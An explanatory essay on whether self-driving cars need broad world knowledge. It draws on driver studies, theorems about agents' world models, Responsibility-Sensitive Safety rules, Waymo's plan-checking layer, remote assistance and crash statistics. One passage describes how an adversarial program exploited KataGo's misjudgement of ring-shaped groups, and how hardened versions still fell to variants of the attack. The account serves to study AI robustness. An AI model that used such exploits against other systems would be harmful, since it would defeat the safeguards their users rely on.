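Experience with another vehicle also seems to help. Car drivers who also ride motorcycles tend to notice motorcycles sooner than other drivers do, and some evidence suggests a similar effect for drivers who cycle. Riders know where a motorcycle is likely to be and how it moves, and they may care more about seeing it. The difference could also exist because people who choose to ride already differ from other drivers. If the effect is real, it is again near transfer, from one use of the road to another.

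These findings don't separate the effects of road knowledge from those of general knowledge. People in all these countries grew up around children, impatient neighbours and heavy objects, so the similar scores across nationalities could come partly from shared general knowledge. The gap between experienced and inexperienced drivers within a country is harder to explain that way.

### Intelligence and crashes

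Another approach is to ask whether people with greater general mental ability crash less. Among large groups of military conscripts in Sweden and Australia, men with lower intelligence scores were more likely to die later in road crashes. Intelligence may not be the cause, because people with less money tend to drive older cars, which protect them less in a crash, and jobs affect how far and when people drive. Money also affects how people learn to drive. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports that 38.5% of applicants from the poorest and least educated neighbourhoods failed their first road test, compared with 25.4% from the most advantaged.

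The Australian study of provisional drivers by Goodhew and colleagues measured mental abilities directly, but its outcome was how quickly drivers spotted hazards in videos, not whether they crashed. Only 22 of the 147 drivers reported having crashed. In predicting response time, working memory had a standardised weight of 0.10 and the test of visual attention had one of −0.02, neither distinguishable from zero. Everyday lapses had a weight of 0.19, which means that a driver one standard deviation more forgetful than average would take about 0.4 seconds longer to respond. All the measures together explained less than 7% of the differences between drivers.

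Goodhew and colleagues suggest that how far young drivers apply their abilities matters more than how much ability they have. Their earlier project on older drivers found the reverse, that crash risk was linked to mental ability but not to everyday lapses. This is probably because some older people's abilities have declined enough to impair their driving, while most young drivers have as much ability as driving needs.

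General ability differs from general knowledge. A person can be quick at puzzles and know nothing about floodwater, so even a strong link between intelligence and crashes would be weak evidence on whether safe driving needs broad world knowledge.

### Fast start or practice alone

This evidence has two plausible interpretations. General knowledge may help people learn quickly and give them a minimum level of competence in strange situations, while practice makes their everyday driving safe. Or practice may account for nearly all of their safety, and general knowledge may matter only because it reduces how much practice they need.

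The crash curve, the 21-year-old beginners and the chess experiments all show how much practice matters, which fits the view that driving skill comes almost entirely from it. The low number of crashes in the first month favours the view that general knowledge helps beginners learn quickly, since most teenagers drive alone for weeks without crashing after a few dozen hours of practice. The older beginners also support this second view, if their advantage comes from knowledge and not just from maturity.

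The evidence that general knowledge gives drivers a minimum level of competence in strange situations is much weaker. It comes mainly from the finding that chess masters lose most of their advantage on random boards, and from the observation that people usually cope when something odd happens on the road. Crash statistics are of little help because they consist mostly of ordinary events such as misjudged left turns and rear-end collisions, and a driver could avoid nearly all of those without knowing what to do about a sinkhole. It seems more likely that general knowledge gives both a fast start and some protection in strange situations, but mostly because it is hard to see what else a driver could use in a scene that no practice has covered.

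Better studies of human drivers would help only up to a point, because researchers can't recruit a control group without world knowledge. Every learner has well over a decade of it. Researchers can compare people who have more with people who have less, but if everyone has enough, those differences won't explain why some people crash and others don't, even if world knowledge is essential to driving. Similarly, a study of drivers who had all passed an eye test might find that eyesight hardly predicted crashes, but that wouldn't show that blind people could drive. A control group would need thousands of hours of driving and no other experience, which only a machine could have.

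## What theorems say a competent agent must have learned

Theorists start by assuming that an agent performs well, then ask what it must have learned, whatever it is made of. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

The theorists look for a world model, an internal model of how the environment responds to actions. A world model can be very narrow, so a system can have one without broad world knowledge. For example, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike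 any in its training.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes steady. One of their examples is an airport control tower dealing with snow and mechanical emergencies. They called a regulator optimal if it made the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. They called this fixed relation between states and actions a model.

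To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. It could make the outcomes less spread out by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall there, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. Switching between those actions is needlessly complicated, so the simplest optimal regulator has one action for each state.

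Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than its title suggests. The theorist John Wentworth objected in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to work out, and that any fixed rule counts as a model. For example, a driverless car that never leaves its parking space produces the same outcome whatever happens in the street. Its outcomes have zero entropy, so by the theorem's standard it is an optimal regulator, and its single action counts as a model of the street. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Conant and Ashby accepted that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex.

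Wentworth also worked out when an agent must store a model. The agent has to receive information in stages, its memory has to be scarce, and the later information has to determine which of many possible tasks it faces. An optimal agent must then keep all the earlier information that could matter to any of those tasks, and the most compact way to do so is to store the probabilities of the system's possible states. If only one task is possible, the agent can forget most of this information.

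Virgo, Biehl and colleagues repaired the theorem differently in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But these beliefs depend partly on how the observer interprets the regulator, and the regulator's model of its environment may be trivial, as it would be for the parked car.

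### What a braking threshold reveals

Later theorems prove more by examining how an agent's choices change when its task changes. The ball in the road gives a simple example. Suppose that braking costs 1 (in some unit of delay and discomfort), that hitting a child costs *C*, and that the chance of a child following the ball is *p*. Suppose also that braking always prevents a collision, and that a car that doesn't brake always hits a child who follows. Carrying on then costs *pC* on average, so the best policy is to brake when

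*pC* > 1

If we gradually raise *C* while keeping the street the same, and the agent starts to brake at *C* = 50, it acts as if *p* = 1/50, or 0.02. An observer can work this out from the agent's choices alone.

The method also works for an imperfect agent. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy. If the agent's regret is never more than 0.1 and it starts braking at *C* = 50, the true value of *p* must be between 0.018 and 0.022. We can therefore learn about the street from a competent agent's choices.

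If *C* never varies, an observer learns much less from the car's choices. Suppose the developers fix the cost of hitting a child at 10,000. Braking then shows only that the car acts as if *p* is above 0.0001, and a car that brakes for every ball without estimating anything would do the same. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A single yes-or-no bet shows only whether an agent treats an event as more or less likely than even. If the agent also chooses between the event and a series of lotteries with known odds, an observer can estimate its probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05.

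### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must know to keep performing well after its environment changes. They describe the environment as a network of variables linked by cause and effect, such as whether a child is playing nearby, whether a ball is in the road and whether a child runs out. A "local intervention" resets one variable without regard to the others, for example by putting a ball in the road whether or not anyone is playing. The agent is told what has changed and must choose well without retraining.

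Suppose a self-driving car's sensors show that a ball in the road fell off a lorry. Balls and children tend to appear together in ordinary driving data, so an agent that has learned only this association will brake as usual. But this ball is not evidence that a child is playing nearby, so braking may be unnecessary. An agent that responds correctly both to this ball and to an ordinary one must have learned something about what causes balls to end up in roads.

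The first theorem says that if an agent is optimal, then for almost all tasks of this kind, an observer who knows its choices under every mixture of local interventions can work out the whole causal network among the variables that affect the outcome, including variables the agent can't see. The second theorem says that if the agent has some regret, the observer can recover an approximate network, which may leave out weak causal links. When the regret is small, the errors in this network grow in proportion to it. The third theorem is the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after such interventions.

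The proof finds mixtures at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose *C* stays at 20, so the agent should brake when the chance of a child exceeds 5%. Mix the ordinary street with an altered one in which a child always runs out. If a share *q* of the streets are altered, the overall chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. An agent that starts braking when *q* reaches 3.06% must be acting as if

0.0306 + 0.9694*p* = 0.05

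which again gives *p* = 0.02. Other mixtures reveal the other probabilities and the causal links.

These theorems are more informative than Conant and Ashby's, but they assume a lot. The agent has to perform well after changes to every variable in the environment, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned less. The theorems also assume that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment on which the outcome depends. Braking for a child who hasn't noticed the car roughly fits this assumption, because the child will run out either way, but merging doesn't, because edging over changes what the other driver does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like merging, though these theorems don't cover them.

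The theorems also imply a limit on training, because no agent, however large, can learn a causal network from data that don't determine it. Without experiments or further assumptions, records of which events happened together usually don't show what caused what. So a developer with millions of hours of driving logs may still lack some of the information a driving system needs to handle the ball from the lorry.

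### Reaching many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment the same and varied the agent's goals. They assumed that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see everything relevant and get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals. The failure rate *δ* measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 reaches it at least 72% of the time.

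Let *P* be the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can estimate *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

The estimates improve as the agent fails less often or can reach deeper goals. Together, they form a model of how the environment responds to every action.

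In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Both involve taking the same action in the same state, say, 100 times. The first goal succeeds if a certain result follows at most *r* times, and the second if it follows more than *r* times. If the result has a 2% chance each time, an optimal agent chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 0 or 1 and switches to "at most *r*" when *r* is 2. The switch shows that the agent treats the chance as roughly 2%.

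The guarantee is weak for rare events. With *P* = 0.02, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, the largest possible error is 0.021, which is more than *P* itself, so the agent could act as if the event never happened and still satisfy the theorem. At a depth of 10,000, the largest possible error falls to about 0.002. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true value for a one-in-a-million event would require goals with a depth of about 220 million. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn about some rare events, and the long tail of driving consists of rare events.

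*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) obtains a tighter bound by testing one action and result at a time. In the first case above, this reduces the largest error from 0.021 to about 0.009. However, the basic procedure checks the agent against the true probability, which the tester must already know.

Richens and colleagues also proved that even an optimal agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities if it pursues only goals it must reach on the next step. Such an agent doesn't need a world model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, and the same action may be best whether it works 90% of the time or 10%.

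The theorem does not clearly apply to the forum argument that a car makes only the kinds of decision people make in a few seconds. The theorem is about the number of steps, and a few seconds of driving can contain many of them. To pass a parked van, a car may have to slow down, move out, check for a pedestrian and move back in.

The main theorem fits driving poorly for other reasons. It assumes that the agent can move between any two states, but a car can't get back from a fatal collision to the moment before it. It also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, but the car can't see the child behind the van. Taxi passengers ask to go to an address, while the goals used in the proof are more like passing a van 100 times and having a pedestrian step out at most twice. Finally, the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent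 uses this information to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by allowing the agent to choose at random and to have an incomplete view of the world. After the first choice in the proof, the agent can move at random until it completes the task, because nothing penalises delay. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, which the agent may never see. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it might need no knowledge of the underlying world.

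### Average and worst-case competence

Most of these results assume that the agent does fairly well at every goal or after every change considered. Nayebi assumes only that it does well on average. He also allows for hidden information and shows that an agent then needs some memory.

Suppose a woman glances at a car's indicator and then looks at her phone. She steps out 90% of the time if she saw the indicator flashing and 10% of the time if it had already stopped, but she looks the same in both cases by the time the car approaches. Nayebi treats prediction as a bet on what will happen, and a car without memory has to make the same bet in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, its average regret is at least 0.44, measured as a share of the best possible chance of winning the bet. A car with low regret on these cases must therefore remember what she saw.

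But if such cases make up only one in 10,000 test situations, and the car is perfect in the others, its average regret is only about 0.00004, which would barely show that it had no memory. An agent that did well in the worst case would need a memory, but worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain. Lu and colleagues prove that any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal, which is a common type, will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal.

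The board game Go shows how large the gap between average and worst-case performance can be. In 2022, researchers trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. The attacker won most of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. It exploited KataGo's tendency to evaluate large ring-shaped groups of its own stones as safe until it was too late to save them. A strong amateur learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help during play.

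Later researchers tried to harden Go programs by training them on positions from the attack, running repeated rounds of attack and defence, and changing the type of neural network. Some of the hardened programs resisted the attacks they had trained against, but new attackers still beat them, mostly with variations on the same attack.

KataGo still had the weakness despite fixed rules, a perfect simulator and an enormous amount of practice. Similarly, a self-driving car's good average record doesn't show that it can handle everything. But most people on the road aren't searching for the car's weaknesses, and a car can often slow down when it is unsure, whereas a Go program has to keep playing. The knowledge KataGo lacked was also about Go, so its defeats don't show that it needed to know about anything else.

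### Acting with almost no model

Roboticists in an older tradition doubt that agents need internal models. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot can keep looking at the world instead of storing a description. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours. The lowest layer kept a robot from bumping into things, and higher layers made it wander or head for distant places.

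The gaze heuristic, a rule for catching a ball, shows how well this can work. Once a high ball is falling, a fielder can watch it and run so that the angle of gaze stays constant. If the ball is at height *h* and horizontal distance *d* from the fielder, a constant angle keeps *h*/*d* constant, so *d* reaches zero when *h* does. The fielder arrives where the ball lands without estimating its speed, its spin or the wind.

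Drivers can use a similar shortcut. If the image of an object straight ahead is growing by 25% of its current width per second, the car will reach the object in about four seconds at the current closing speed. The driver doesn't need to know what the object is, how big it is or how far away it is.

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes the same point about animals, many of which thrive in their own surroundings with little ability to reason from an internal model. Richens and colleagues accept that systems built without explicit models have done well at many tasks, but argue that they may learn models implicitly. Their theorem doesn't conflict with the gaze heuristic, because the heuristic serves a single goal. A fielder who also had to bet on how far the ball would travel would need to know more about its flight.

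Rules like these need something to track. A fielder can use the gaze heuristic to reach a ball in the air, but a driver can't infer from the angle of a ball crossing the road that a child is behind a parked car. Brooks's robots could react to an obstacle once they sensed it. A car that works this way may react to the child too late, unless its developers have added a rule for balls in the road.

### Which variables matter on a road

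In all the theorems, the model an agent must learn depends on its task. Richens and Everitt's agent has to learn about the variables that affect its outcome under the changes considered. Richens, Abel and colleagues' agent has to learn how its actions move the environment between a given set of states. Lu and colleagues point out that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever doesn't matter to its goals. None of this requires broad knowledge of the world, and a self-driving car could drive excellently without a model of things unrelated to driving.

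But a theorist has to specify the variables before applying any of these theorems. For an ordinary street, the theorist might list the positions and speeds of road users, the traffic lights and the parked vehicles. If the road floods, the depth of the water also matters. On another day, it matters that schools are on holiday, or that a worker has just carried away a "road closed" sign. Driving is an open-world task, so nobody can complete the list in advance. The theorems imply nothing about what the car has learned about variables missing from the list.

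Someone could instead require low regret after every change that can occur on a road. If the other assumptions held, the car would need a model of floodwater, toys, school holidays and much else, which would overlap heavily with broad world knowledge. But the theorems don't restrict where the knowledge comes from, so a narrow system with enough driving data could also satisfy their conditions.

Low regret also requires more than safety. In the braking example, a car that brakes for every ball, whatever *C* is, never hits the child. It has high regret when *C* is low, because it brakes when it shouldn't, and we can infer nothing about *p* from its choices. A car that stops whenever a scene looks unfamiliar, or that follows formal rules for safe distance, may also be safe despite high regret, and the theorems don't rule out such a car.

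## How a narrow system can be made safe without broad knowledge

Driverless services already use substitutes for understanding. Developers limit where a car drives, equip it with detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, check its plans against fixed rules, and program it to stop or request human help when it can't resolve a situation. These measures don't require the car to understand what a child or a toy is, but each works only under certain conditions.

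### Choosing and mapping the streets

Restricting a self-driving car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive, keeps it away from things it can't handle. A service that runs only in a desert city hardly needs to deal with snow. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, which NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a notice from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes as driving without human intervention, but only in restricted areas or conditions.

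A boundary on a map is easy to enforce, because the software only has to compare the car's position with a line. Limits on conditions such as weather are harder to enforce, because rain can start in the middle of a trip and the car has to recognise that it is leaving its domain. Someone also has to know which dangers to exclude, such as an underpass that floods. Developers cannot exclude every danger this way, because unexpected things can happen on any street.

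A detailed map of the domain can record which lane is for buses and which traffic light controls a left turn, so the car doesn't have to work this out from the scene. Waymo treats its maps as a kind of memory that is especially useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. The onboard computer can then focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. When the map doesn't match what the sensors detect, however, the car has to determine which to rely on. If the sensors don't detect a stop sign that is on the map, the city may have removed it, or a lorry may be hiding it.

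### Detecting things without naming them

A camera system trained to recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians may miss a sofa that has fallen off a van. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect the sofa's shape even if the software has no category for sofas. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust, and cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three than when Waymo left out any of them.

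Using several sensors can also reduce the data needed to show that a system is safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose that a driverless car should cause at most one death per billion hours of driving. Confirming directly that a sensing system meets that standard would take about a billion hours of data. But if a car has two independent systems that each make a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion, and developers can check each system with roughly 100,000 hours of recordings. This calculation holds only if the systems fail independently, and heavy spray from a lorry could blind a camera and a lidar at the same time.

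Detecting a solid object ahead isn't enough to determine how dangerous it would be to hit. An empty cardboard box can have the same shape as a concrete block, and braking hard for the box risks a collision if a lorry is close behind. Other hazards may not be detected as solid objects. A deep puddle looks much like a flat surface, and a fallen power line is thin enough to miss.

### A safe following distance

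Developers can also give the car rules that apply no matter why another road user behaves as they do. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. They argued that test driving alone could not establish safety, because showing that a car meets their target would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

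Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. It aims for the car never to cause a crash, and to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes where it can. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop the others from hitting it. The rules require the car not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to give way when someone wrongly takes its right of way, to be careful where it can't see, and to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

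The first of these rules leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at speed *v* behind a car travelling at speed *u*. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for, at a rate *B*. It stops after travelling

*u*² / (2*B*)

The driverless car takes a time *t* to respond and may be accelerating at a rate *a* until then. It covers *vt* + ½*at*² during the response and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, which takes a further (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*). To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

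*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

If this is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the front car is slower, it stays slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, or about 45 mph. The driverless car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 3 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The driverless car travels 10.4 metres before it brakes, reaching 21.5 m/s, and another 57.8 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

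If the assumptions hold, a car that starts with a safe gap and responds this way whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of RSS with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. The rule also works in heavy traffic, because the car can calculate a separate limit for each nearby vehicle and obey the strictest.

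The rule replaces knowledge of why the driver in front braked. A distance of 43 metres is enough whether the cause was a child, a dog or a phone call.

### What the rule assumes about other people

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s². At 10 m/s², a driverless car following at 43 metres could hit it at about 14 mph. Developers could allow for any braking by treating the front car as already stopped, but the gap would then have to be 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this would prevent normal traffic flow, and want regulators to choose reasonable limits. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) describes one way to inform that choice, by deriving "reasonably foreseeable" limits on other road users' speed and braking from recordings of their behaviour.

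The car also needs an accurate estimate of its own braking ability. If a wet road reduces its braking to 3 m/s² while the car in front can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance rises from 43 to 62 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) found that allowing for the worst case in such conditions can greatly restrict what the car may do, and that in some situations no guarantee of safety is possible.

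Pedestrians require stronger assumptions. In one RSS example, a person is standing on a residential road. She may speed up at 2 m/s² for half a second, which moves her 25 centimetres, and she then needs another 25 centimetres to stop. The car must therefore be able to stay at least 50 centimetres away from her. That distance is enough only if she notices the car and stops, which a child chasing a ball may not do.

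The rules also depend on the kind of street. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must be cautious around them. On some other roads with a pavement, RSS lets the car assume that nobody will suddenly run into the road, although it must still brake for anyone who steps out at a safe distance. The car can't work out the kind of street from physics, so that information has to come from a person or a map.

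How safely the car treats a hidden child depends almost entirely on what it assumes about road users it cannot see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car which assumed the worst about every blind spot could never pull out past a building, because another car might be coming at any speed. They therefore let the car assume that hidden road users behave reasonably, for example that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not run out. On that assumption, a car could pass the parked cars in the ball example at normal speed, hit the child and still not be responsible under the rules. Developers can choose a stricter assumption near a school, or after a ball appears, but they would be writing their own knowledge of children into the rule.

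Critics and defenders of RSS argued about this in the forum post *Proveably safe self driving cars* and its comments. One critic thought a car could satisfy the rules and still drive very recklessly around pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. The poster replied that no driver can get anywhere and also be sure of never hitting someone who jumps out from behind an obstacle, so the fair standard is responsible driving. That standard is reasonable for assigning blame, but a careful human driver who sees the ball slows down anyway, and a car that doesn't is less safe.

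Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, suggested calling the approach "provable safety modulo assumptions", so that researchers could measure progress by how much they reduce the assumptions. The author added the phrase to the post's title.

### Checking each planned path

Rules like these can also restrain a neural network whose decisions nobody fully understands. In 2025, Waymo described a separate "validation layer" in the car that checks the paths its main model proposes. According to Waymo's 2026 account, the layer tests every proposed path against traffic laws and fixed physical limits, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer also uses machine learning, so it is more than a list of rules.

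Waymo rejects a purely end-to-end network partly because it is hard to see how such a network reaches a decision, and so hard to check the decision. Waymo's own model also produces a list of objects and a layout of the road, which the checker can compare with the planned path. Thirumalai argued to Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't reload and try again. He said Waymo had found that purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo has not published the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how far short those systems fell. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo because of its head start.

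The layer may also be less independent than it sounds. In the 2025 account, the model that generates the car's paths also produces signals for checking them. If the model misplaces a cyclist and the checker relies on the same estimate, a dangerous path could pass. A checker can also miss a danger that breaks none of its rules. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane, a case where Waymo relies on a general-purpose model to suggest another route.

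A commenter on *Proveably safe self driving cars* doubted that a simple checker would be enough, because it would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The author replied that, unless the car is changing lanes, the checker mostly has to limit its speed. This seems right for ordinary traffic, and it makes driving easier to check than many tasks, because the car can nearly always brake. But the checker then depends much more on slowing or stopping being safe.

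### When stopping is safe

Engineers call a safe stopped state a "minimal risk condition". According to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a driverless truck that asks remote staff for help and gets no answer should carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. Other companies say their vehicles will also pull over or stop safely if they lose the connection.

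A car that stops because it lacks the knowledge to handle a situation may need that same knowledge to choose a good place to stop. A stationary car is harmless in a parking bay but dangerous on a railway crossing, in a tunnel filling with smoke or across the exit of a fire station. A map can mark the crossing and the fire station, but it can't show that firefighters laid a hose across the street five minutes ago or that an ambulance needs the empty space beside the kerb.

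After the Waymo car struck the child in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. That was probably the right response, but it left the lane blocked. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

A fallback that works for one car, such as stopping, can also fail for a fleet. Traffic can usually get round a single stopped car, but Guillaud (2026) reports in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* that stalled robotaxis added to serious jams in San Francisco during a December blackout and again on 4 July.

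The car also has to detect when it should be unsure. Dietterich argues that any proof of safety in an open world fails at this step. Software can detect an unfamiliar scene only if its internal representation distinguishes that scene from familiar ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. If a network represents floodwater the same way as wet tarmac, it may report high confidence, and the car may drive on.

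Slowing down early avoids part of this problem, because a lower speed helps with most hazards, including ones the car hasn't recognised. It also makes trips slower, as do planners that allow for a pedestrian behind every van.

### Asking a person

When a driverless car has stopped or its confidence is low, it can send images to a person who has the broad knowledge it lacks. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often this happens. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to say.

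According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators used to require about one remote operator for every three cars, according to the website Human Progress. The site cites the Waymo figures as evidence that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

Those figures rule out the idea that people are secretly driving the cars, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the cars ask for advice. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives over 400,000 rides a week, which leaves a little under two minutes of staff time per ride. If an answer takes ten seconds, that would be enough for about ten answers on every ride. The true number may be far lower, since agents also do other work and spend time waiting.

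Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that Motional's cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but these shares don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

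Remote staff mostly answer questions, approve a plan or suggest a path, and the car can reject the suggestion. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. According to Tesla's letter, its staff can take direct control as a last resort and drive the car at up to 10 mph.

Remote staff are too slow to help with a sudden hazard such as the ball. Waymo's median one-way transmission delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, but a complete answer takes seconds. Waymo says its requests to agents aren't designed for avoiding collisions in real time.

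People can also give the wrong answer when they have plenty of time. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop signs extended. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB reports that nobody was hurt and that five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

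The car's first response had been correct. The agent surely knew what a school bus was but gave a wrong answer, and the car accepted it. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore unsafe advice. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it has less basis for rejecting an answer to a question it couldn't settle itself.

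### Knowledge held around the car

Mapmakers, engineers and remote staff therefore hold much of the world knowledge in these services. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports research suggesting that driverless taxi services spread work across other roles instead of removing people from the business. Knowledge is spread in the same way, so the car can be narrow even though the whole system that keeps it safe, including these people, is not.

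Cars acquire some of this knowledge over time. Motional says that paths its remote staff have reviewed can become training data, so its cars need less help later. Suppose a remote staff member sees a street full of people in football shirts, realises that a match has just ended and sends the car another way. Developers can train the car on that decision without teaching it anything about football. The car may then handle the crowd after the next match but not a funeral procession, unless the pattern it learned covers both. It is still a narrow system, but a person with broad knowledge produced some of its training data.

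Dietterich, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that an organisation also has to keep a system safe after releasing it, by looking for anomalies and near misses, finding their causes and changing the design. He thinks the biggest threat to this work is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover. If a company lays off the people who update its maps, its cars can become less safe even if their software doesn't change.

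## The crash record of driverless cars

Waymo is the only driverless service that publishes enough data for outsiders to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The main outside comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, and about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas and years.

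### How the institute counted crashes

People and driverless-car companies report crashes under different rules. American drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the press release for the study, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. During the study period, a federal order made companies report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Comparing the raw reports would make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

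Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records covering all companies, leaving 977 incidents. After reading the companies' written accounts, they excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't crashes, and two more that lacked a usable account. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%), counting every "maybe" as a "yes" to be conservative. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

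Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Both figures exclude freeways, which the driverless cars did not use in those years. The table below gives Waymo's crashes and the number human drivers would have had over the same distance at their average rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
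|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Crashes with an injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 4 | 27 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Side-on and angled crashes | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Crashes with a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
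| Crashes with a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

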